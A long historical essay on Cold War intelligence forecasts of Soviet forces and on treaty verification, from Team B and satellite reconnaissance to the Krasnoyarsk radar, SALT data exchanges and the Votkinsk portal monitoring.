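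Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, used errors of this kind to attack the idea that exaggerated fears were driving an arms race. His *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) collected 51 forecasts from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements to Congress on his programmes. Wohlstetter preferred these to the intelligence estimates because the secretary used them to justify weapons and had said that his high figures were above the agencies' highest. Eleven of the forecasts concerned ICBMs, and the rest concerned submarine missiles and bombers. The middle of the predicted range exceeded the actual Soviet force in only two of the 51 forecasts, and the high end reached it in only nine.

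He then separated the launchers the Americans had already seen from those they were guessing about. A silo took about a year and a half to finish, so forecasters could predict the near future by counting the silos under construction. Their forecasts for ICBM launchers already under construction were on average only 3 per cent too low, but for launchers the Soviets had not yet started, the actual increase was on average three times the predicted one.

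Forecasting the total hid much of this error. Suppose the Soviets will eventually have 1,000 launchers and satellites have already photographed 500. A forecaster who predicts only a third of the remaining growth will forecast about 667, which looks two-thirds right, although half of the final total was already visible.

In a reply printed with Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that he had chosen his example carefully. They argued that few analysts believed Americans always overestimated, and that the threat from ICBMs depended on accuracy and MIRVs as well as numbers. Officials had expected Soviet MIRVs too early. They had also overestimated Soviet missile defences and expected Chinese ICBMs too soon, and had used those forecasts to justify American weapons. Halperin and Stone added that secret estimates are a poor guide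 to the political effect of a threat, because officials can make a small threat look large by choosing what to release.

Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official broadly sympathetic to Wohlstetter, recalled a forecast that the Soviets would deploy some 2,000 long-range ABM interceptors and a further 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 they had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. Nitze thought the forecast had been reasonable and that the Soviets had changed course because MIRVs would have overwhelmed their defences. If so, the American response helped make the forecast wrong.

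Wohlstetter's figures refute the claim that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. He claimed only that officials erred in both directions, and his figures don't show that fear had little to do with American weapons. Satellites were best at counting launchers, while his critics were mostly talking about things satellites could not count.

### Team B

In the 1960s the intelligence agencies had forecast too small a Soviet force. As that force overtook the American one in numbers, some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, came to believe that the agencies were also too complacent about Soviet aims. In 1975 they proposed giving the secret evidence to outside experts, who would write a rival estimate. William Colby, the director of the CIA, resisted the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

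Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions, missile accuracy and air defence. The third, on Soviet objectives, is usually known as "Team B". Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, led it, and Nitze was among its advisers. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), carried a note that the views were the authors' own. The organisers had deliberately chosen members "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did, and gave them at most twelve weeks.

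Team B had no important new photographs. It argued that the agencies relied too much on "hard data" from satellites and other technical sources, neglected what Soviet leaders and generals wrote, and instead assumed that Russians thought like Americans. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the agencies saw a Soviet silo as part of a deterrent. Team B saw the same silo, together with Soviet civil defence, buried command posts and military doctrine, as preparation to fight and win a nuclear war.

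This criticism was serious, because the agencies had underestimated Soviet ICBMs for years by attributing American ideas of sufficiency to Moscow. But Team B then made specific claims, and Garthoff, who had worked on the agencies' estimates, concludes that virtually all of those claims proved wrong.

| Team B's position in 1976 | What happened, according to Garthoff |
|---|---|
| The Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, able to reach the United States | They had 235, and intended them for targets in Europe and Asia |
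| The agencies were wrong to expect few SS-16 mobile ICBMs | The Soviets deployed none |
| The Soviets could quickly convert shorter-range SS-20 missiles into ICBMs | They converted none |
| The Soviets would field a mobile ABM system | They did not |
| The civilian economy was not restraining Soviet strategic forces | Growth in military spending had just slowed, and stayed slow for nine years |
| Within ten years Moscow might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament |

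The claim that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war is harder to check because it is about beliefs. Garthoff has found no evidence that they ever thought so, but he concedes that intelligence could not settle the question at the time and still cannot settle it completely.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) took no position on who was right about the Soviets. It found that outside review was a good idea and that the two technical panels had been useful, but that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome. Picking a panel for its pessimism is close to the definition of threat inflation, since such a panel cannot provide a disinterested reading. The agencies' own reading was not necessarily disinterested either, but they at least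 included people who disagreed with one another.

### Warheads and accuracy

In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side. Because satellites could check the total, the argument moved to how many warheads the missiles carried and how accurately they would land, neither of which can be seen in a photograph of a closed silo.

The accuracy of Soviet missiles was critical because the United States kept 1,054 ICBMs in hardened silos, which only a very close hit would destroy. American analysts estimated that accuracy from test flights. After two Soviet missiles did better than expected in tests in late 1977 and early 1978, the agencies concluded that American silos would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. Politicians spoke of a "window of vulnerability". Team B had also overestimated Soviet accuracy, but Garthoff attributes the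 agencies' mistake to the tests. A reassessment lowered the accuracy estimates by early 1984, and the next estimate moved the projected danger ten years later.

The agencies also began to overestimate warheads. Every year from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest figure in their range was above the number the Soviets deployed. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) records that some projections in the 1970s ran as high as 14,000 warheads on Soviet ICBMs alone by the mid-1980s. Garthoff puts the 1990 total for Soviet ICBMs, submarines and long-range bombers at 10,700.

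New weapons also tended to arrive later than the agencies expected. Of 17 new or modernised Soviet systems, ten were late and only one was early. The agencies overestimated the growth in Soviet military spending too. They put it at 4 to 5 per cent a year from 1976, but in 1982 CIA analysts worked out that the rate was about 2 per cent and that spending on weapons had hardly grown. Officials who had cited the higher figure to argue for a larger American budget stopped mentioning it.

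### The biological weapons programme

Soviet biological weapons are the main case of the opposite mistake, underestimating a threat. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of vaccines and drugs. American satellites could photograph the buildings but not the tanks inside, and tanks for growing anthrax look much like tanks for growing a vaccine.

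In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation credible for years. Western governments learned that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

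This lends some support to Team B's complaint about relying on what satellites could see. For instance, the agencies had been reassured by the lack of evidence of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines, while Team B had been alarmed by it. In 1960 the Army had been right to treat the failure to find ICBM sites as evidence that there were few of them, because a thorough search would find something as large as an ICBM site, but even a thorough search can miss a laboratory. The lack of evidence was therefore weak grounds for reassurance about submarine detection, but it was no grounds for alarm either, and the threat Team B feared never appeared.

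### The Chinese silo fields

In June 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California announced that commercial satellite pictures showed 119 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the Chinese desert. China previously had about 20 ICBM silos. Within weeks other analysts found a second field near Hami and a third near Ordos. The Federation of American Scientists, an independent research group, has since counted about 320 silos in the three fields, and the Pentagon puts the number at more than 300.

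The researchers recognised the silos by comparing them with a Chinese training site they already knew, much as Corona's interpreters had recognised Yurya. The pictures did not show how many missiles China would put in them. A closed silo looks the same whether it is loaded or empty. Jeffrey Lewis, who led the Middlebury work, suggested that China might move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to aim at all of them. The United States had considered a similar scheme for its MX missile in the 1970s.

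In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos with missiles usually credited with one warhead each. Outside analysts cannot confirm that number from commercial images. If China eventually fills all 320 silos with a larger missile carrying three warheads, the fields will hold 960 warheads, more than nine times as many as 100 single-warhead missiles would carry. The images show how many silos there are and where, and are consistent with either warhead total. It is now hard to exaggerate or play down the Chinese force through the silo count, but still easy to do so through assumptions about what is in the silos and what China will build next.

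## How each side came to leave the other's satellites alone

The Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, but they never fired at the Corona satellites that took over its work. At first they had no weapon that could reach a satellite. By October 1970 they were testing one, yet in 1972 they signed two agreements in which each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

### From protest to silence

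An aircraft needs permission to cross another country. Governments had recognised each other's sovereignty over their airspace in the Chicago Convention of 1944, and the U-2 had plainly entered Soviet airspace. Satellites were a harder case because nobody had agreed where airspace ended and outer space began. The Soviets had also weakened their own case against satellite overflights in 1957, when they sent Sputnik over other countries without asking permission.

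The Soviets objected to satellite reconnaissance anyway. In October 1960 G. Zhukov, a Soviet writer on international law, argued in a Moscow journal that existing law did not allow espionage by satellite. The Soviets then tried to have the United Nations outlaw satellite reconnaissance, according to Harris's *Breakout Part I*, a draft report for the US arms control agency from about 1976. In 1962 Soviet diplomats proposed a declaration on outer space that would have banned collecting intelligence from orbit.

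In April 1962 the Soviets launched Kosmos 4, their first successful photographic satellite, and during 1963 their objections to satellite reconnaissance faded. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977) records that in July 1963 Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that satellites could check a nuclear test ban in place of inspectors. In December the Soviets voted for a UN resolution on outer space that did not ban spying.

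The Soviets most likely stopped complaining about American satellites because they now had their own to protect. The timing fits, though they may also have tired of a complaint that changed nothing. More direct evidence comes from a late-1970 American account of the arms talks, which noted the Soviets' "desire to protect their own satellite capability", according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*.

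Harris doubted that the Soviets had conceded anything in law. The 1963 resolution required countries to use space in accordance with international law, and Zhukov had already argued that international law forbade espionage. Soviet lawyers distinguished espionage from peaceful "observation" without defining the boundary. Harris feared that the distinction might depend on how sharp the pictures were. The best American satellite photographs showed details about half a foot across, while American intelligence estimated the figure for the best Soviet ones at three feet. If the Soviets discovered the difference, they might decide that the American satellites were engaged in espionage.

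Other Americans replied that both sides had let each other's satellites pass for about 14 years, and that a practice countries follow consistently can become law. Harris answered that the Soviets had never accepted spying as part of that custom. He was right that they had kept a legal argument in reserve, but they never used it to justify an attack on a satellite.

Both governments also kept quiet about their satellites. American officials were not supposed to acknowledge even the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance. This secrecy protected the technology and probably made the satellites easier to tolerate. Harris thought Soviet leaders could privately put up with satellite photography, but that public discussion might force them to respond, especially if their allies were watching.

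### Secrecy and public reassurance

The secrecy became awkward in 1969, when Richard Nixon's administration was preparing for the SALT negotiations. Members of Congress would want to know how the United States could catch a Soviet violation, and the administration could not answer truthfully without mentioning satellites that the government did not officially acknowledge.

In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, sent a top-secret paper to the Secretaries of State and Defense and the directors of the CIA and the arms control agency. He proposed an "open satellite system" used solely to verify a treaty. Both countries could use such satellites publicly while continuing to hide their spy satellites. If a secret satellite found a violation, the open system would give the United States a basis for challenging Moscow without revealing the secret one.

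Paine's colleagues did not adopt the plan. An open satellite with excellent cameras would have revealed much of what the United States could do, while one with poor cameras would have reassured few senators. The two governments instead adopted a euphemism, "national technical means" of verification (NTM). The phrase covers a country's own satellites, radars and listening posts when used to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory. The Soviets contributed the word "technical", which implicitly excludes human spies (Perry 1977, *Breakout Warning*).

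The conflict continued despite the euphemism. In late 1970 the French press reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the American spy satellites, had no sign of interference. But NATO officials began to worry that the SALT agreement might not protect satellites, and the NRO asked that the officials be told that Washington did not openly discuss satellite reconnaissance. President Jimmy Carter acknowledged the satellites in October 1978. The Soviets continued to leave them alone, so admitting they existed was, at least by then, less dangerous than the NRO had feared.

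The NRO also worried that American negotiators expected too much of its satellites. One of its officers wrote that Major Harold Coyle, its representative in the verification group, needed to "temper the optimism". Another complained that other agencies were speaking for the NRO about verification. The NRO calculated that in the worst case it would need six Hexagon and six Gambit missions a year instead of four of each. Hexagon would have to cover built-up areas twice every six months to look for mobile missile defences, and Gambit would have to look at naval weapons every two months.

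These officials had a stake in the argument. The White House had cancelled Hexagon in the spring of 1969 to save money. Roland Inlow, the CIA analyst who had worked on the missile gap, then wrote papers showing that the American proposals for SALT depended on Hexagon's photographs, and Nixon reversed the cancellation. The NRO learned that a treaty could justify more satellites. Its warnings also had merit, because some of the proposed rules were hard to verify.

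Negotiators considered banning tests of multiple-warhead missiles, or MIRVs, by forbidding any test that released multiple objects in space. A rule that broad could also have stopped the American spy satellites that were supposed to check it, because they dropped their film in capsules. Corona and Gambit carried two capsules each, and Hexagon would carry four. In October 1969 Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reported that he could find no reliable way to tell a capsule from a warhead. Capsules usually slowed down sooner in the atmosphere, but engineers could test warheads that behaved similarly. Weight, propulsion and time of release did not reliably distinguish the two either.

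### The rules of 1972

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defences to two areas in each country, and the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement set nearly identical verification rules. The treaty's text appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*.

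Each country was to use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". This wording made satellite verification legitimate without mentioning satellites, but left open which methods were lawful. Soviet negotiators had said informally in 1970 that U-2 flights were espionage, but Perry could not establish whether they objected to the use of aircraft or to detailed pictures. The American delegation did not press them.

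The Americans wanted to state for the record that neither side would have to change how it currently used its satellites. The Soviets at first agreed not to respond to this statement, but in February 1972 they said they would reply that Article XII needed no interpretation. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted an agreed statement, while the State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency preferred no statement about the legality of current practices. Coyle noted speculation that, without one, the Soviets might someday challenge the satellites or the American listening posts in other countries. Article XII as signed does not contain such a statement.

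Each country also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. That ruled out shooting down, jamming or blinding the satellites that checked the treaty, but not developing and testing weapons that could do so. The promise covered these satellites only while they were verifying the agreements. A satellite that counted missile silos might also help an army in a regional war, and Harris doubted that the promise protected it then.

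Finally, each country promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". For example, a government could not cover a missile silo to hide a forbidden enlargement. It could still hide anything the agreements did not limit. It also did not have to change its existing practices for construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so if it already assembled a weapon under a roof, it could continue to do so. Perry reports that Americans later thought the Soviets had taken unfair advantage of this exemption.

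Harris's main criticism was that the rules protected what was already easy to see. They barred a country from hiding its launchers but let it hide research on missile accuracy or on ways to find submarines. The criticism is fair, but the promise not to hide launchers still had some value. American satellites had already photographed Soviet launchers for a decade without Soviet consent, but the promise gave Washington grounds, which it had largely lacked before 1972, to complain if the Soviets covered one with a tarpaulin.

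The rule in the ABM Treaty lapsed when the United States withdrew in June 2002, a date given in the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

### Why the bargain held

No court or international police force could enforce these promises, but if the Soviets had attacked an American satellite, the United States could have attacked theirs or abandoned the agreements. Perry thought the Soviets could not secretly stop American satellites from flying over their country, and that stopping them would mean openly abandoning détente, the improvement in relations between the two countries.

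The bargain also spared both sides from admitting inspectors, because satellites let each side count the other's silos without opening its own. The United States had demanded inspections on Soviet soil since 1946, and the Soviets had usually dismissed them as an excuse for espionage. By July 1968 the Americans were privately willing to do without inspections, but they kept asking for them until 1970, when Moscow refused for good. Perry doubted that the Americans would have accepted inspections in the end, since Soviet inspectors could have gone from silo to silo examining the insides of American warheads.

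John Newhouse, a historian of the talks whom Perry quotes, observed that the United States concealed little, so the Soviets gained less from satellite reconnaissance than the Americans did. Losing their satellites would presumably have hurt the Soviets less too, which made the threat of American retaliation a weaker deterrent. Still, the Soviets had shown in 1970 that they cared about keeping their satellites.

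In Perry's account, the Americans also assumed that their satellites could detect a serious violation and that the Soviets, believing this, would not attempt one. Sidney Graybeal, who represented the United States in talks on compliance from 1973 to 1976, thought that Soviet uncertainty about American capabilities was one of the best deterrents to cheating. This was another reason not to tell the American public exactly what the satellites could detect.

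Interference that looked like an accident was more dangerous than an open attack. By 1977 the United States had only a small reserve of satellites. The newer ones lasted longer but were far more expensive, so losing one could leave a long gap in coverage. Perry thought it unlikely, but worried that the Soviets might cause such a gap, blame a technical failure and deploy weapons before the Americans could restore coverage.

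Observers could also suspect an attack where there was none. In 1975 American analysts investigated signs that the Soviets might have used something like a laser to blind satellites. They concluded that the satellites had detected large fires at broken gas pipelines. Several newspapers still reported a Soviet violation, and officials had to explain the fires publicly.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

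In the second week of the talks, the Americans had proposed a forum for questions like these, according to a document in the Ford Library. The two countries set up the Standing Consultative Commission under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, and it met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They discussed possible violations and "situations which may be considered ambiguous", and worked out procedures for dismantling weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the Commission could not impose sanctions.

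Its meetings were private. Neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent, although Graybeal said this did not give them a veto over their governments. Robert Buchheim, his successor, argued in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the rule made the exchanges more candid. Officials could ask about a strange building without anyone publicly accusing the Soviets of cheating, but the public had to trust a process it could not observe.

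The hearing record includes a State Department account of the disputes so far. The table shows several of them.

| What the other side questioned | The reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, 1973 | They were protected launch-control posts | The Americans found evidence that this was true and closed the matter in 1977 |
| A Soviet air-defence radar apparently tracking ballistic missiles, 1973–74 | The Soviets had not tested it for missile defence | The activity soon stopped |
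| Old Soviet ICBM launchers due for dismantling, early 1976 | The Soviets admitted that 41 were late before the Americans could ask | They finished the work and met an American demand to hold back new missile submarines until then |
| A large net over a silo at a Soviet test range, 1977 | The Interim Agreement did not apply to it | The Soviets later removed the net |
| New American early-warning radars, 1978 | The ABM Treaty allowed them | The Soviets took note of the explanation |

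The radar in the table belonged to the SA-5, the air-defence missile behind the long argument over the sites near Tallinn. A Soviet official had already told the Americans in June 1970 that turning the SA-5 into a missile defence would require replacing virtually all its components. The Space Review reports that Sayre Stevens, a CIA official who was there, thought this substantially settled the question. When the radar caused new suspicion, the Americans could raise it directly with the Soviets instead of planning for the worst. The activity stopped, perhaps because of the complaint or perhaps because the Soviets had finished, but the Americans never learned for certain why.

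The Soviets used the concealment rule too. From 1973, American crews working on silos for the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. The Americans said the shelters only kept out the weather. Moscow objected that they hid the work from satellites, and Graybeal considered this the one legitimate Soviet complaint. In 1977 the Americans reduced the size of the shelters by almost half. The Soviets still objected, and in May 1979 the Americans stopped using the shelters so that Soviet satellites could photograph the silos better.

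The Commission could do much less about a rule that only one side accepted. The Interim Agreement restricted "heavy" missiles, but the Soviets would not agree on a definition. The Americans announced their own, which counted any missile much bigger than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from the Heritage Foundation, gives its volume as about 100 cubic metres, compared with 69 for the missile it replaced. The Americans complained, but the State Department acknowledged that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. The negotiators had to write a definition into the next treaty.

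Critics concluded that Moscow would exploit every ambiguity. The Senate Intelligence Committee agreed and expected the Soviets to continue nearly all their concealment practices, but it also called the Commission a valuable forum. I find these views compatible, because if a country exploits ambiguities, there is good reason to have a place to discuss them.

### Encrypted telemetry

During a test flight, a missile sends measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. A rival who intercepts these signals can also learn about the missile. American ground stations, ships and aircraft collected Soviet telemetry, and from 1970 a satellite called Rhyolite did too. In the 1970s the Soviets began to encrypt some of it.

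The encryption did not clearly violate the Interim Agreement, which limited launchers, and the Americans could count those in photographs. The State Department concluded that encryption would violate the agreement only if it impeded verification, and that it had not done so.

The Heritage Foundation's study describes a case in which encryption fed American fears. The Soviets reportedly encrypted signals from the SS-20, a mobile missile that could not reach most of the United States. American analysts eventually decoded the signals and came to believe that the missile had flown with some 2,000 pounds of ballast. If the Soviets replaced the ballast with fuel, the SS-20 might fly far enough to serve as an ICBM, as Team B had warned. The State Department replied that there was no evidence of such a change and that the United States would detect the necessary long-range tests. The worst interpretation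 was wrong, but the encryption gave Americans a reason to suspect that the Soviets were hiding something.

Telemetry mattered more under SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, because the treaty distinguished light missiles from heavy ones by the weight of the missile and its payload. The treaty prohibited deliberately denying telemetry when this impeded verification, but allowed encryption that did not.

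The negotiators did not specify which signals the Americans needed, and Graybeal was glad they had not. A precise list would have shown the Soviets which signals the Americans could intercept and use, and allowed them to encrypt everything else. A vague rule kept American methods secret and left Washington free to object to new practices.

The disadvantage of Graybeal's vague rule appeared in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's administration accused the Soviets of encrypting too much. To prove it, the Americans would have had to explain what information they were missing, and therefore reveal what they could normally obtain. The United States had also never ratified SALT II. The rule was probably the best available while both sides insisted on protecting their intelligence methods, but it gave the Commission no clear way to settle a dispute.

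### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The rule on early-warning radars was much easier to check, because a satellite could photograph where a radar was and which way it faced. These huge radars detect approaching missiles, but a country could also use them to guide interceptors. They take years to build, so a government that already had them in the right places could build a nationwide missile defence more quickly. Article VI of the ABM Treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, where they would be little use for defending the interior.

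In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of miles from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. It closely resembled an early-warning radar that the Soviets were building at Pechora, in the north of the country, and if it had the same purpose, it was plainly illegal.

The Soviets said that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1972 the two countries had agreed to exempt large radars built for that purpose or for use as national technical means. This weakened the rule, because the exemption depended on a radar's purpose, while the rest of the rule depended on things a camera could see. The Americans had reasons to want the exemption, since they built a large radar on Shemya Island in Alaska partly to track satellites and verify treaties. But the Krasnoyarsk radar's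 appearance and position made the Soviet explanation hard to believe.

By then the Commission was poorly placed to resolve the matter. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how its role shrank during Reagan's first term, while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. In 1985 the administration formally declared the radar a violation. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records that Reagan also raised Soviet compliance in general with Mikhail Gorbachev at their summits in 1985 and 1986, and complained that the Soviets had still not corrected their violations.

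Some American officials saw the radar as preparation for a nationwide missile defence. It was more likely an early-warning radar that the Soviets had put inland because building on the remote north-eastern coast would have been slower and more expensive. That would still have broken the treaty, but for a less alarming reason. The satellite photographs were good evidence of the violation but much weaker evidence of the motive.

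In September 1987 the Soviets let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished site. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar, which had never gone into service, violated the ABM Treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it.

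## How treaty data exchanges worked

American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar without Soviet help, and American analysts counted Soviet missile silos the same way throughout the 1970s. The Soviet government had not confirmed the count, so it was awkward to use as evidence. If analysts have photographed 48 silos in one region and then find a 49th, they may have missed it earlier or the Soviets may have just built it, but in neither case has the Soviet government made a false statement.

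Now suppose Moscow has declared 48 silos in that region and listed their locations. The 49th silo is no easier to find, but a single sighting shows that the declaration is wrong, and the Americans can object without first working out why. Checking the list is also much easier than searching a whole country for an unknown number of missiles, as they had to do in 1960. A government that lies on one line of the list has to keep every later report consistent with the lie.

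In 1972 the Soviets declared almost nothing about their forces, but by 2010 Russia had agreed to report how many warheads each of its long-range missiles carried.

### Bargaining with American figures

The SALT I negotiators discussed Soviet weapons using American names and numbers, partly because the Soviet diplomats knew so little about their own country's arsenal. *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974) describes a session where Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, became confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile, although the SS-9 was far larger. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, corrected him. Ogarkov also urged an American delegate to stop discussing Soviet hardware in such detail, because such things "need not concern our civilian colleagues".

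Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had the same problem. At a conference whose transcript is held by the National Security Archive, an American research library, he recalled that Soviet names for bombers and missiles were secret even from him. He used "Backfire", the Western name for a Soviet bomber, in his telegrams to Moscow, and the only picture of one he ever saw was in an American magazine. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, whether Soviet negotiators could visit a factory or an airfield to see what they were negotiating about, but this was impossible.

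The limit on Soviet missile submarines shows how the bargaining worked. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, an American record of the talks, describes how Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained the figures to a Soviet deputy minister. The Americans thought the Soviets had 41 to 43 modern Y-class submarines. Kissinger expected Y-class boats to replace the older G and H classes, bringing the total to 48. He then allowed for the Soviets to trade in their old SS-7 and SS-8 land-based missiles for submarine ones, bringing it to 62. He had given these figures to Dobrynin. When Brezhnev later handed him a paper listing 62 submarines and 950 launchers, Kissinger assumed that both governments were working from his numbers. The Soviets had in fact calculated the 48 differently. Kissinger rejected their reasoning but said it made no difference to him how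 they had arrived at 62.

The Soviets had accepted a ceiling without saying how many submarines they already had, which made some difference to verification. If the American estimate of 41 to 43 was wrong, no Soviet official had lied about it. The Americans had also told the Soviets their estimate, which the Soviets could compare with the real number to learn how many submarines, if any, the Americans had missed.

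### The agreed data base of SALT II

On 18 June 1979, when Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, each government formally declared how many weapons of each kind it possessed.

| Declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 144 |
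| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

They also signed a memorandum with agreed figures for 1 November 1978. Comparing the figures for the two dates shows how fast each side was modernising. In seven and a half months the Soviets added 32 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs and 16 for submarine missiles with MIRVs, while the American figures for both types did not change.

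The declared totals also made the treaty's effect easy to calculate. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives a final ceiling of 2,250 launchers and bombers, so the Soviets would have had to dismantle 254. The Standing Consultative Commission was to keep the data up to date.

The Americans probably learned little from the memorandum's figures, because they had photographed the launchers for years. The two sides called the data "agreed" because each had compared the other's numbers with its own intelligence and accepted them. After the exchange, Moscow could no longer dispute the starting count. But the memorandum gave only totals and left out the launchers' locations, the types of missile in them and the number of warheads the missiles carried.

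Brezhnev gave Carter a separate written statement that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year. This production limit was harder to verify by satellite than the number of launchers.

The two governments were to update the data when the treaty entered into force, but the United States never ratified it.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, a Russian account from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, calls it the first treaty in this field to provide for a full and detailed exchange of data. Each side listed its missiles and launchers site by site. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists, watched the missiles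 being destroyed, and returned to confirm that each site had stopped working with the missiles. After that, they could make further visits at short notice.

A complete ban is simpler to check than a ceiling because a single missile is a violation, but a missile factory at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, complicated the checking. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an ICBM that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, and left the plant in similar railway wagons, so an inspector beside the track could not tell which one was inside.

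The INF Treaty kept Americans out of the missile factory, as the Soviets wanted, but it allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live outside the fence, patrol the perimeter and watch the gates around the clock for up to 13 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history, explains that the inspectors had to distinguish the two-stage SS-20 from the three-stage SS-25 while the missile was in a closed canister inside a steel wagon. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25, so they had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres.

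The inspection worked in stages:

1. The inspectors measured and weighed every wagon leaving the plant. They could let a wagon go if it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile in its canister.
2. They could take an image of a larger wagon to find the length and diameter of the missile inside.
3. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have the Soviets open the end of it, so that they could look at the missile directly.

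The eight openings guarded against the most obvious trick, putting an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister, because the Soviets could not know in advance which canisters the Americans would open. The inspectors learned the outside dimensions of a modern Soviet ICBM, but very little about its guidance, its warhead or how the factory built it.

Soviet negotiators had proposed the sensors in Geneva, but the two sides still argued over the X-ray machine, which the Americans called CargoScan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, by June 1989, a year after the treaty entered into force, the Soviets had not finished the machine's buildings or approved its technical documents. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* recounts how the dispute peaked in March 1990, when an ICBM left Votkinsk while the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready. Officials then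 agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the rules, and it was scanning wagons by the end of the month. For most of the first two years, inspectors had to rely on measurements and opened canisters.

Soviet inspectors had the same rights at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile. They could stop any vehicle above an agreed size. The arrangement was mostly for reciprocity, since the Soviets had much less to find out: the Americans were not building a permitted missile that resembled a banned one.

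### From launchers to warheads

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 and which lasted until December 2009, limited each side to 6,000 warheads. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and each side multiplied that number by the launchers it could see, rather than adding up the warheads actually on each missile. If a type counted as ten warheads and the Soviets had 40 of those missiles, they would count as 400 warheads, even if the Soviets had loaded only six on each, or 240 in all. The method gave a ceiling on what those launchers could hold, and nobody had to look inside a missile.

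START I also required both countries to share telemetry from their missile flight tests openly, with limited exceptions. The Americans needed this data to know how each type of missile performed. *Verification of New START*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, describes START I verification as relying heavily on this exchange. The two countries had earlier disputed the encryption of test signals, but under the treaty they routinely exchanged recordings of them.

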